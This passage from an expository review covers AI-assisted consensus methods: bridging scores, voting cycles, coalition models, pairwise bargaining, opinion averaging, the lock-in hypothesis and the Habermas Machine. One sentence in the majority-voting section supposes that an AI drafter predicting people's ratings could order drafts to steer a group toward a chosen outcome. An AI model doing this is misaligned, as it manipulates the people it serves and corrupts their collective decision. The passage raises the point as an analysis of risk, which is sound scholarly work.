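| World leaders | Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 |
| World leaders | International fund for a long-term solution | 93% | 3 |
| World leaders | Include civil society in peace talks | 94% | 4 |
| World leaders | Coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 |
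| Residents | Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Residents | Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Residents | Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
| Residents | Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Residents | Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

The order of the demands depended on the counting rule. Konya and colleagues also calculated a Dowdall score, which gives one point for each first place, half a point for each second, a third of a point for each third, and so on. The call to recognise both sides' trauma came second in the runoff but had the lowest Dowdall score of the five demands to world leaders. The ceasefire demand came first under both rules.

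Participants voted directly on the finished texts, so the result does not depend on the accuracy of GPT-4 or of the predicted votes. But it reflects the views of people who had already chosen to work for peace, and Konya and colleagues warn against treating their answers as the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general.

### Inoffensive statements and hidden conflict

Critics object that bridging favours statements nobody minds. Konya and colleagues accept part of this, noting that people on opposite sides agree more easily on abstract statements than on specific ones. Their results fit this pattern only loosely, since condemning violence did better than demanding an end to the occupation, but so did the more contentious demand for a ceasefire and the release of hostages. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on Community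 Notes at X, warn that AI writers could settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style to pass the bridging rule.

Bridging can also pick a statement that hardly anyone supports. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who agree on everything within their own party, except that one Republican and one Democrat share a few views with each other. A statement of those shared views has 1% support in each party. Under the highest-minimum rule, it beats a statement that all the Republicans accept and all the Democrats reject. Organisers can prevent this by requiring a minimum level of support, as Konya and colleagues did when they selected answers by this rule.

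Even a popular bridging statement can hide a conflict. If the council published only statement 2, readers would not learn that every supporter of cameras accepts a plan for the whole centre, or that every opponent wants a vote first.

Defenders reply that bridging was never meant to remove disagreement. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, who helped develop the idea, describe its aim as greater trust and understanding across divides, "creating space for productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation". There is also some evidence against the charge of blandness. In survey experiments, Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen by the bridging formula made readers less likely to agree with misleading claims, which an empty note would be unlikely to do. In the Polis data described earlier, ambiguous statements had no reliable advantage. Dong and colleagues, including Thorburn and other bridging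 researchers, suggest that a vague proposal may fail to reassure either side about what would happen in practice.

The Polis result addresses only part of the objection, because a statement can be clear and still avoid the dispute. Everyone may understand "The town should obey the law when it installs cameras" the same way, and both camps would probably support it. Konya and colleagues propose combining the bridging score with a measure of how concrete a statement is, but they had no automated way to measure this.

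Hidden conflict is easier to address, since organisers can publish each camp's acceptance rates or put a slate beside the bridging statement. This may be risky in a war. Konya and colleagues withheld each side's results because they feared someone might use them to deepen the division.

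## Whether rounds of proposal and vote come to an end

A group can apply an acceptance rule only to the drafts it has seen, but a drafter can always write another. The text has converged if no further draft would replace the current one. If nobody's opinion changes, whether the text converges depends mostly on how much support a new draft needs to replace the current one.

### When every change needs everyone's consent

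Suppose a new draft replaces the current one only if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the current one. Each replacement leaves someone better off and nobody worse off, so the group can never return to a text it has dropped. If the number of possible texts is finite, the rounds must end.

A word limit makes the number of possible drafts finite, but that number is far too large to be a useful bound on how many times a draft can be replaced. Ratings can give a smaller bound. Suppose five residents rate each draft from 1 to 7 in whole numbers, and a replacement must raise at least one rating and lower none. Each replacement then raises the total by at least one point. The total cannot start below 5 or go above 35, so there can be at most 30 replacements.

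A statement is Pareto-optimal if no other available statement is better for someone and worse for nobody. The rounds of proposal and vote are sure to end at such a statement only if the drafter tries every possible improvement. For example, if a clause requiring warning signs would please Dan and bother nobody, a text without it is not Pareto-optimal. But if the drafter never proposes the clause, the text stays as it is, and the organisers see only that changes have stopped.

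The final text also depends on the first draft. Suppose Asha and Edith would rate four texts like this:

| Text | Asha | Edith |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras across the centre | 7 | 1 |
| Cameras in the car park | 4 | 2 |
| Cameras in the car park, recordings deleted after 14 days | 4 | 3 |
| No cameras | 1 | 7 |

If the first draft proposes cameras in the car park, the loop adds the deletion rule and stops. If the draft proposes cameras across the centre, the loop stops immediately, because Asha would lose from any change. If the draft proposes no cameras, Edith blocks every alternative. All three final texts are Pareto-optimal.

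Requiring unanimous consent would also have changed the outcome of the council's original loop. Asha liked the second draft slightly less than the first, so she could have blocked it and left the town with the first, which only three of the five residents accepted.

### How majority votes can go in circles

Majority voting removes the veto, but the guarantee that the loop will stop goes with it. Suppose Bill, Dan and Asha are choosing between four texts:

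- x: Install cameras in the car park.
- y: Install the same cameras in the car park, but pay twice as much for them.
- a: Install no cameras, and improve the street lighting.
- b: Install cameras across the centre.

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 (Bill) | x, y, b, a |
| 2 (Dan) | a, x, y, b |
| 3 (Asha) | b, a, x, y |

Asha prefers lighting to cameras in the car park because only the lighting would help protect her shop. The current text is x, and the drafter proposes a, b and y in turn:

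| Vote | In favour of the change | New text |
|---|---|---|
| a against x | Dan and Asha | a |
| b against a | Bill and Asha | b |
| y against b | Bill and Dan | y |

Each change wins by two votes to one, yet all three voters prefer x to y. If the drafter proposes x again, it wins unanimously and the cycle can restart. Nobody has changed their mind or voted dishonestly, and the final text depends only on when the organisers stop.

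McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that majority rule is generally open to such cycles when policies vary in more than one respect. A camera policy might vary in the number of cameras and the number of days the council keeps recordings, so each policy is a point on a plane. In the simplest version of the theorem, from 1976, each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. Unless there is a policy that no other would beat in a majority vote, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, even to one that everybody likes less than the starting point. The 1979 version covers almost any pair of policies under weaker assumptions, namely that voters' preferences vary continuously and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

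Unbeaten policies are rare in two or more dimensions. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain why in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. They call a line a median line if no more than half of the voters' ideal points lie on each side of it. With an odd number of voters, a policy is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. If three voters' ideal points form a triangle, its three sides are all median lines, and they have no point in common, so no policy is unbeaten.

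The theorem establishes that a path exists, but a loop need not follow it. To steer a group along the path, someone must know how everyone would vote, and the voters must support even tiny improvements without looking ahead. The group must also vote on drafts one at a time, each against the latest winner. Many validation loops could work this way, and an AI drafter that predicts people's ratings may have better information about their preferences than a committee chair would, so it could order the drafts to favor a particular outcome.

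Majority rule tends to pull policies towards the centre. Feld and colleagues measure this with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line. If its radius is r, a single vote can move the policy at most 2r further from the circle's centre, and k votes at most 2kr. But two votes are enough to move the policy to any point closer to the centre than its current position.

Limiting proposals to small edits makes it even harder for the policy to move outward. In one example, the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 units from the current policy. From 10 units out, one vote can move the policy only about 0.6 units further away, and from 30 units out, only 0.2. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most groups, and typically smaller with more voters, so large swings are a greater risk for a group of five than for a sample of a thousand.

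When an unbeaten policy does exist and the number of voters is odd, each successful proposal in this model is closer to that policy than the last, so cycles cannot occur. With an even number of voters, the unbeaten policy may not win a majority against every alternative. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) show in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* that a finite series of majority votes can still reach it from any starting point, but the drafter would have to find that series.

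### Ways to prevent cycles

One way to make the rounds end is to vote on a single quantity. Suppose the only open question is how long the council keeps recordings, and five residents want 0, 7, 14, 30 and 60 days. Each likes a proposal less the further it is from their ideal, a pattern called single-peaked preferences. As *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) recounts, Duncan Black showed that the option closest to the median voter's ideal then beats every other. Here that option is 14 days, so once the drafter has proposed it, no alternative can beat it.

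Most statements raise several questions. Organisers can put each to a separate vote, but the answers may constrain one another. For example, a town that votes against cameras will have no recordings to delete. *The Condorcet set* examines majority votes on linked yes/no questions, where earlier decisions can force later ones. It finds that a version of McKelvey's result holds for some sets of questions but not for others.

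Requiring a supermajority also helps prevent cycles, but the threshold has to rise with the number of drafts. MacIver (2017) points out in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* that with N options, majorities of 1 − 1/N can still form a cycle, but larger ones cannot. A cycle through N texts takes N votes, and if less than 1/N of the group opposes each change, at least one person must support them all. That person would have to prefer each text to the one before it all the way round the cycle, which is impossible. The threshold must therefore be above 75% for four drafts and above 99% for a hundred.

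*Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) presents a more general theorem by Nakamura, which also shows what the council could gain from a four-fifths rule. Suppose a new draft needs the support of four of the five residents to replace the current one. Any four groups of four residents have at least one resident in common, but five such groups may have none. So with up to four drafts, at least one is certain to be unbeaten, but five drafts can form a cycle in which each is beaten by another.

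Lower thresholds work if preferences are less varied. *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979) proves that, under standard assumptions, the threshold needed to guarantee an unbeaten policy depends on the number of dimensions. It must be above two thirds for two dimensions and above three quarters for three. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) shows that a 64% majority eliminates all cycles if people's attitudes are similar enough. The organisers of a loop would need evidence of that similarity before relying on the 64% figure.

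A fixed number of rounds ends any loop, but the last winning text may still lose to another draft. Organisers can add a final vote between that text and the original, much as parliaments often vote on the status quo last. This prevents the group from adopting a text that a majority likes less than the original, although another draft could still beat the winner. In the three-voter example, y would lose the final vote to x by three votes to none.

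### Coalitions that merge around a compromise

People can also build a majority by gathering supporters. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) models this process, which it calls deliberative coalition formation. Each person belongs to a coalition that backs one proposal. People will support any proposal they prefer to the status quo (having no cameras, for example), and they want to be in a large coalition. A deliberation succeeds if everyone who approves of a most popular proposal ends up backing it.

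The model has four kinds of move. In the table, n is the number of people.

| Move | What happens | Maximum number of moves | Where success is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | One person joins a coalition at least as large as their own | n² | Not even when all proposals lie on a line |
| Following | A whole coalition adopts another's proposal | n² | On a line |
| Merging | Two coalitions unite behind a new proposal | n² | On a line, or on a tree that branches out from the status quo |
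| Compromise | Members of two coalitions form a larger one, and dissenters stay behind | 2ⁿ | In any number of dimensions, if enough proposals are available |

The process always ends because large coalitions tend to grow as small ones shrink. If one person leaves a coalition of three for another coalition of three, the sizes become two and four, and the sum of their squares rises from 18 to 20. Every deviation raises this sum by at least 2, and the sum cannot exceed n², where n is the number of people.

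A deliberation can end without finding a proposal that everyone prefers to the status quo, even when one exists. Suppose five residents back cameras across the centre, five back better lighting, and neither side accepts the other's plan. All ten would prefer cameras in the car park to the status quo, but no coalition backs that proposal. A merger can introduce it, but deviation and following cannot, so a deliberation limited to those two moves stops there.

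The model avoids majority cycles because people compare a proposal with the status quo, not with the proposal they currently support. Asha might therefore leave a coalition that wants cameras across the centre and join a larger one that supports the car park plan, although she likes that plan less. A text that wins this way could still lose a direct vote against another.

Finding the compromise can be the hardest part. *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2022) lowers the upper limit on the number of compromise moves from nⁿ to 2ⁿ, but also proves that some deliberations take exponentially many. When proposals are answers to a list of yes/no questions, deciding whether any set of answers would satisfy everyone is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A computer can check all of the roughly one million sets of answers to 20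 questions, but 60 questions have more than a quintillion. With these proposals, compromises between two coalitions may also miss the most popular option, and the number of coalitions that must compromise together to reach it can grow exponentially with the number of questions.

Neither study specifies who writes the compromises. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) used a language model to write them in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*. They simulated groups of 10 to 1,000 people. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote each person's ideal text, a sentence of up to 15 words about dealing with global warming. A second program turned each sentence into 512 numbers so that the researchers could measure how close two sentences were in meaning.

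In each round, the software picked two coalitions and GPT-3.5 wrote ten sentences combining their texts. The software then proposed the sentence closest to the average of the two, weighted toward the larger coalition. Simulated members joined the new coalition if its sentence was closer to their ideal than the status quo was. In some runs, they might also accept a sentence that was further away. The process stopped when one coalition contained a majority.

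| How GPT-3.5 wrote the proposal | Average rounds to a majority |
|---|---|
| Ten combined sentences, closest one chosen (three prompts) | 4.8 to 5.5 |
| One combined sentence | 7.5 |
| One random sentence | 41.8 |

Writing several candidates and choosing between them clearly saved time. But even random sentences eventually produced a majority, presumably because a proposal only had to improve on the status quo, so a quick majority is weak evidence of a good compromise.

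Briman and colleagues also tested "coalition discipline", where nobody could leave a coalition unless enough of its members approved the new proposal. Discipline made the process less certain to finish. When members also refused anything worse than the status quo, some runs still had no majority after 10,000 rounds. But discipline also brought the winning sentence closer, on average, to its supporters' ideals.

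No people voted in these simulations. The software treated closeness in meaning as approval, which may be a poor guide to what people would accept. For example, it might place "install cameras" near "do not install cameras" because the sentences share a topic and most of their words. The simulations also stopped at the first majority, so they do not show whether a later proposal would have broken it up.

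### Bargaining in pairs

In *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017) divide the work among pairs of people:

1. Start with one person's favourite text.
2. Pick two people at random and ask them to agree on a text. If they fail, the current one stays.
3. Give the result to another random pair as their starting point.
4. Stop after a set number of rounds.

Pairs can make progress where a whole group would be stuck. If everyone had to agree at once on how long to keep recordings, the group could not change a period that was already between the shortest and longest ideals, because any change would move it further from someone's ideal. Dharan, Guru and Sun (2023) describe this deadlock in *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining*.

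Fain and colleagues assume that each pair reaches the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. If a is the current text and o the new one, the pair u and v choose the o that maximises

(d(u, a) − d(u, o)) × (d(v, a) − d(v, o))

Here d is the distance between a person's ideal text and the text in question, so each bracket is what one person gains from the change. Neither person may lose. If several texts tie, the pair picks the one closest to a. If the text is a set of separate yes/no questions of equal importance, the pair's answer goes into the text where they agree, and the current answer stays where they disagree.

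Suppose 60% of residents want cameras in the market square. A random pair both want them with probability 0.36 and both oppose them with probability 0.16. The rest of the time, the pair disagree and leave the text alone. If f is the share in favour, the long-run probability that the text includes the cameras is

f² / (f² + (1 − f)²)

For f = 0.6, this is 69%. The probability converges, but the text never settles, because sooner or later two opponents will meet and remove the cameras, and two supporters will later put them back. Fain and colleagues prove that the probabilities of whole texts also converge, approaching a single stable distribution wherever the process starts.

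They also prove a limit on the total distance between the text and everyone's ideals. In a town of 100 people, including the cameras goes against the wishes of 40 residents, and leaving them out goes against the wishes of 60. Over the long run, the text goes against the wishes of about 46 residents on average, 15% more than the best possible result. However the town is divided, the average total distance eventually comes to at most 1.208 times the minimum. It falls below 1.22 times the minimum within nine rounds, which need no more than 20 randomly chosen people, however large the population.

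These figures apply to "median graphs", in which any three texts have a single middle point. Such graphs include lines, grids, trees and lists of yes/no questions. On them, the text is also Pareto-optimal whichever round the organisers stop at. In other settings, the text can be, on average, three times as far from people's preferred texts as the best text for the group. That happens when every pair of people has a text that they slightly prefer to the group's best one but that everyone else dislikes.

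By comparison, any method that always picks one person's favourite text can, even on a median graph, choose a text whose total distance from everyone's favourites is up to twice the minimum. The advantage of bargaining depends on people behaving roughly as Nash's model predicts, and Dharan and colleagues note that behavioural studies often find they do not. For example, one person may be more persuasive than the other or have less to lose if talks fail. Fain and colleagues left experiments with real groups to future work.

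If the council had a complete list of independent yes/no questions, it could get the lowest total cost by taking a majority vote on each. Bargaining is more useful when two residents might come up with an option that nobody has listed. If the organisers use bargaining, they should be careful about publishing only the last text, which in this example would have a 31% chance of leaving out cameras that most residents want. They could instead report how often each version appeared over many rounds.

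## Whether people's opinions converge, and on what

The voting and bargaining models described so far treat each person's preferences as fixed, so only the text can change. In practice, people read one another's criticisms and may change their minds between rounds. If Dan comes to think that cameras prevent more crime than he assumed, he may accept a draft he rejected last week, although nobody has edited it. But people can also come to share an opinion that is false or that leaves out much of what they collectively know, so a shared opinion is not always more trustworthy than a text that merely survives a vote.

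### Averaging one another's opinions

The standard model of moving opinions assumes that people average. John French described a version of it in the 1950s to study power in groups. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the general form as a way for experts to combine their probability estimates. Each person gives a weight to everyone's current opinion, including their own, and the weights add up to 1. The person's next opinion is the weighted average:

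x_i(t + 1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the weight person i gives to person j. Everyone updates at the same time in each round, and the weights stay the same.

Suppose Asha thinks there is a 90% chance that cameras would reduce break-ins, and Dan thinks the chance is 10%. Asha gives her own opinion a weight of 0.9 and Dan's a weight of 0.1. Dan gives his own opinion a weight of 0.7 and Asha's a weight of 0.3.

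| Round | Asha | Dan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | less than 0.01 |

The gap shrinks by 40% in each round, and both opinions approach 0.70. That is much closer to Asha's starting point of 0.9 than to Dan's 0.1, because he gives her opinion a weight of 0.3 while she gives his only 0.1. She therefore has three times his influence, or 0.75 of the total to his 0.25, and 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. In larger groups, as Golub (2025) explains in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, a person also has more influence when the people who listen to them are influential themselves.

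Opinions are sure to converge if everyone influences everyone else, directly or through other people, and the group doesn't get stuck in a repeating pattern. If the town consists of two camps that ignore each other, the first condition fails, and each camp may settle on its own opinion. The second condition fails if Asha and Dan each adopt the other's opinion completely, because they would then swap 0.9 and 0.1 forever. According to *Consensus in Models for Opinion Dynamics with Generalized-Bias* (2024), a simple way to meet the second condition is for each person to keep some weight on their own opinion.

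Neither condition concerns accuracy. According to Golub, if people start with independent guesses that are correct on average, the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. Suppose every resident of a town gives the editor of the local paper a weight of 0.1, while the editor gives 0.6 to their own opinion and spreads the other 0.4 among the residents. The editor then has a fifth of the total influence, whether the town has 100 residents or 100,000, and a fifth of any error in the editor's first guess ends up in the consensus. An AI drafter whose summary everyone reads could be in a similar position.

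*Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (2019) objects that averaging leaves people open to manipulation, because one person can pull the others as far as they like by taking a more extreme position. If Dan wants the council to keep recordings for 7 days and Asha demands 1,000, the weights above bring them both to about 752 days. In reality, Dan would presumably stop listening to her. Medians are less sensitive to extreme answers. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes a contest in which about 800 visitors to an English fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. A few guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed the median.

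Averaging can also make a group's beliefs inconsistent. In another example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent. The averages are €103,000 per worker, 30 million workers and a GDP of about €3,016 billion, but the first two figures imply €3,090 billion. The medians are inconsistent too. If the experts gave one another equal weight on every question, they would all end up believing the inconsistent averages.

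### Lehrer and Wagner's case for averaging

DeGroot left the philosophical justification of his model to others. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner argued that repeated averaging leads to a rational consensus. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, distinguish this from a compromise, where people accept the outcome but privately keep their old views. In a consensus, everyone adopts the result as their own opinion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

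1. Each member of a group has an estimate and some respect for the others as judges of the question.
2. Weights that add up to 1 can express this respect. Someone who gives everyone else a weight of zero is being dogmatic.
3. Anyone who gives the others some weight should move to the weighted average, since keeping the old estimate amounts to giving them none.
4. If the new estimates still differ, the same reasoning applies again.
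5. Repeated averaging brings everyone to the same estimate, under weak conditions.

Lehrer concluded that lasting disagreement among experts must come from incomplete exchange of information, dogmatism or a failure to understand the mathematics. Kelly (2006) takes this to mean that people with the same information and a little respect for one another cannot rationally go on disagreeing.

Step 3 will persuade only people who already think that averaging is the way to show respect. Asha may respect Dan but keep her estimate because she sees no independent sign that the mistake is hers. Martini and colleagues offer a partial reply. It would be odd for Asha to say, "I think the chance is 90%, but someone I trust on such matters thinks it is 10%," and change nothing. She should reconsider either her estimate or her trust in Dan. She could trust him less, but if everybody did that, the group would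 never decide anything.

If Asha respects Dan, this reply gives her a reason to do something about their disagreement, but not to choose one kind of average over another. Suppose she first estimates that the cameras would prevent 90 break-ins, and he estimates 10. With the same weights as before, ordinary averaging leads them to 70, while geometric averaging, which multiplies estimates instead of adding them, leads them to 52.

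Step 4 has a more serious problem. Dan moved from 0.10 to 0.34 in the first round because he listened to Asha. If she now moves towards his new figure, she is responding partly to her own opinion, and neither has learned anything more about cameras. Lehrer and Wagner suggest another interpretation, in which later rounds represent different kinds of respect. The first set of weights reflects what people know about cameras, the second how good they are at recognising who knows about cameras, the third how good they are at recognising people with that skill, and so on. Martini and colleagues object that nobody can make such judgements beyond the first few levels, and that the higher levels should count for less because people are worse at them.

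Repeated averaging also gives stubborn people more influence. Asha has most of the influence because she gives Dan so little weight, not because she knows more. If she had given him a weight of 0.3, as he gave her, they would have converged on 0.50. Lehrer and Wagner want the weights to reflect expertise, but Martini and colleagues cite research on expert judgement that usually found no positive correlation between how expert people seem and how well they perform.

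Martini and colleagues find the model more convincing when there is no fact to get right, as when friends choose a restaurant. The weights can then represent how much people care about each other's wishes. A friend who keeps asking for Thai food probably wants it badly, so the others have a good reason to concede more in the next round. People who want to agree also have a reason to continue until they do. But Martini and colleagues acknowledge that the friend may be stubborn only because she doesn't care what the others want.

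A decision about cameras involves both kinds of question. Dan should not change his estimate of the effect on break-ins just to please Asha, but he might reasonably compromise on how much privacy to trade for safety. A higher rating from him could reflect a change in either view, or just social pressure.

### Treating opinions as evidence

Someone who averages opinions moves towards the other person's, whereas a Bayesian, who revises probabilities by the rules of probability theory, asks what the other person must have seen to hold that opinion. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two Bayesians start with the same probabilities, called priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on indefinitely.

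Aumann illustrates the idea with a coin of unknown bias, where every possible bias is equally likely at first. Two people each toss it once. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Equal averaging would have given the same result. But if both had seen heads, both would have said 2/3, and averaging would have left them there. Two Bayesians would realise that there had been two heads and move to 3/4. So people who already agree can still learn from each other's opinions, and they may end up outside the range of their initial opinions. Bradley (2006), in *Reaching a consensus*, argues more generally that Bayesian learning from others is in tension with the constraints that theorists usually place on a group's combined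 opinion.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two Bayesians with the same priors who take turns announcing their probabilities always agree eventually, if each can have only a finite number of different pieces of information. In some cases, both people repeat the same conflicting figures for many rounds before they suddenly agree.

People can agree without having pooled what they know. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, give an example with two fair coins. Suppose Asha sees one coin and Dan sees the other, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. Both say 50%, because the coin they can't see is equally likely to be heads or tails. Each would have said 50% whatever their own coin showed, so neither learns anything about the other's coin from the answer. If Asha told Dan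 that her coin was heads, he would know whether the coins match.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare, because they require an exact coincidence. If both coins had a 51% chance of landing heads, a person who saw heads would say 51% and a person who saw tails would say 49%, so one announcement would reveal how that person's coin landed. This is less reassuring for a validation loop, because few people could make that inference and both figures would probably become a 4 on a rating scale from 1 to 7.

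Agreement is more informative when people's evidence overlaps. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that agreement pools everyone's information if, given the truth, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, as with several noisy measurements of the same temperature. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, prove a related result for evidence with diminishing returns, where each item is worth less to someone who already has the others. In such cases, people who nearly agree are close to the answer that their combined evidence supports.

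The two coins are the opposite case, because each is useless alone but decisive with the other. Local knowledge can work this way too. Asha may know that most break-ins happen after midnight, and Dan may know that the proposed cameras record poorly in the dark. Neither fact alone is much help in judging whether the cameras would work, but together they are a strong argument against this model of camera. Participants might never combine the two facts if the loop collects only ratings, but they might if it circulates written reasons.

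Ending an exchange when the answers stop changing can also be a mistake. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct an example in which two people take turns stating a probability. Each says 1/4 twice, and then both say 3/4. After the first announcement, each repetition of 1/4 rules out some possibilities, because a person with different information would have announced certainty instead. An organiser who stopped after four identical answers would have recorded 1/4 as the group's opinion. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that any finite sequence of opinions could be the start of a rational exchange, unless someone claims certainty and the next speaker disagrees. So a record of changing probabilities is a poor guide to how well people are reasoning.

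All these results assume common priors. Aumann observed that people who respect one another still disagree about probabilities. This might count against the assumption, but biased reasoning could also explain the disagreement. He thought efforts to reconcile probabilities, including the Delphi method, made sense when people had different information but not when their priors differed "innately". The results also concern only the probability of events. Edith objects to being filmed in public whether or not cameras prevent break-ins, so she could accept everyone's evidence and still reject the plan.

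### The lock-in hypothesis

People can more easily count the same evidence twice when they hear their own opinions from a source that seems independent. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models create this problem on a large scale. Developers train the models on what people write and prefer, people adopt some of what they read in the models' output, and developers train new versions on the result. The paper predicts that this cycle will reduce the diversity of opinion and could entrench false beliefs.

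In their mathematical model, a language model and a group of people estimate an unknown number, each taking a new, slightly inaccurate measurement at every step. Each person has a private estimate based only on their own measurements, and an overall estimate that also uses the language model's reports. The language model combines its own measurements with everyone's overall estimates. It multiplies each person's stated confidence by a trust weight, λ₁, and people multiply the language model's stated confidence by another, λ₂. Nobody corrects for their own estimate already being included in the one they receive.

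Qiu and colleagues prove that the overall estimates converge on the truth if the number of people multiplied by λ₁ and λ₂ is at most 1. If the product is above 1, the probability of this is zero, and the group becomes very confident of a wrong number. With 100 people and both trust weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25. Evidence then comes back with a quarter of its original weight after going round the loop once and a sixteenth after going round twice, so new measurements gradually correct the early errors. With both trust weights at 0.2, the product is 4. Evidence comes back with 4 times its original weight, then 16 times, so the first few measurements outweigh everything that follows.

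The group makes this mistake even with an endless supply of new evidence. Each person's private estimate still approaches the truth, but the evidence recirculated through the loop outweighs it. In a group of 100 people, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. Some large groups may avoid the mistake because people may give less weight to each opinion as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. Someone who realised that the language model was repeating the group's own opinions could also discount what it reported.

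Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in words. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an "authority" that read all their opinions and sent back a summary. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert and updated their views after consulting it. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at around 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average rose from close to 0.5 to around 0.9 over 200 rounds.

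Equal averaging would have left that group near 0.5, so it doesn't explain the result. The authority may have favoured whichever opinion was more common or more forcefully worded. The agents had instructions on how much to trust the authority, and no new facts entered the discussion. Groups of AI agents can also agree much more readily than the people they represent, as Shao found with the logic puzzle. The simulation shows that the process can happen among copies of one model, which is weak evidence about people.

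For evidence from real users, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a website over about a year. They used software to extract the concepts in users' messages and arrange them in a tree, with related concepts close together. Their main measure of diversity is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

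The diversity of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after the switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

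These data do not show that users came to believe anything false, or that anyone's opinion changed. If half the users wrote in favour of cameras and half against, the messages could contain a narrow range of concepts while opinion remained evenly split. Even if new versions did cause the drops, the feedback loop may not be the reason. A new version may be better at some tasks and so attract different questions, or it may answer in a style that leads to different follow-up messages. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

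They propose randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. Influence is easier to study in a validation loop than in a year of chatbot traffic, because organisers can ask people for their opinions before and after they see a draft, as in the Habermas Machine experiments.

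## The Habermas Machine experiments

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports the Habermas Machine experiments, which had a before-and-after design. The researchers recruited 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, though no single comparison used them all. Participants tended to prefer the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and after an hour with the machine, more of them were on the same side of the question. The researchers also tested several less favorable explanations, using some controls that are more convincing than others.

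### From the 2022 system to the Habermas Machine

Bakker and colleagues' forerunner had no criticism round. When members started on different sides of a question, one of its statements won at least mild agreement from everyone in 40.8% of rounds. Leaving people's opinions out of the draft lowered their agreement by about half a point on a seven-point scale but barely affected how they rated its quality. This suggests people were responding to the text's position as well as to good writing. But someone can agree with a carefully worded statement without changing their view on the original question, and the 2022 study could not show whether views had changed.

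To pick the best of its drafts, the forerunner combined the members' predicted ratings using the formula

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement, n is the number of people, and α sets how much the formula favours equality. With α = 0, W is the average. As α grows, W approaches the lowest predicted agreement in the group. A draft with predicted ratings of 6, 6, 6 and 2 beats one with four ratings of 4 if the average counts, but loses if only the lowest rating counts. Bakker and colleagues compared the average, the minimum and an intermediate rule, and found no reliable difference in how people rated the winning statements.

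The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of ratings. Tessler and colleagues (2026) explain that combining ratings assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate.

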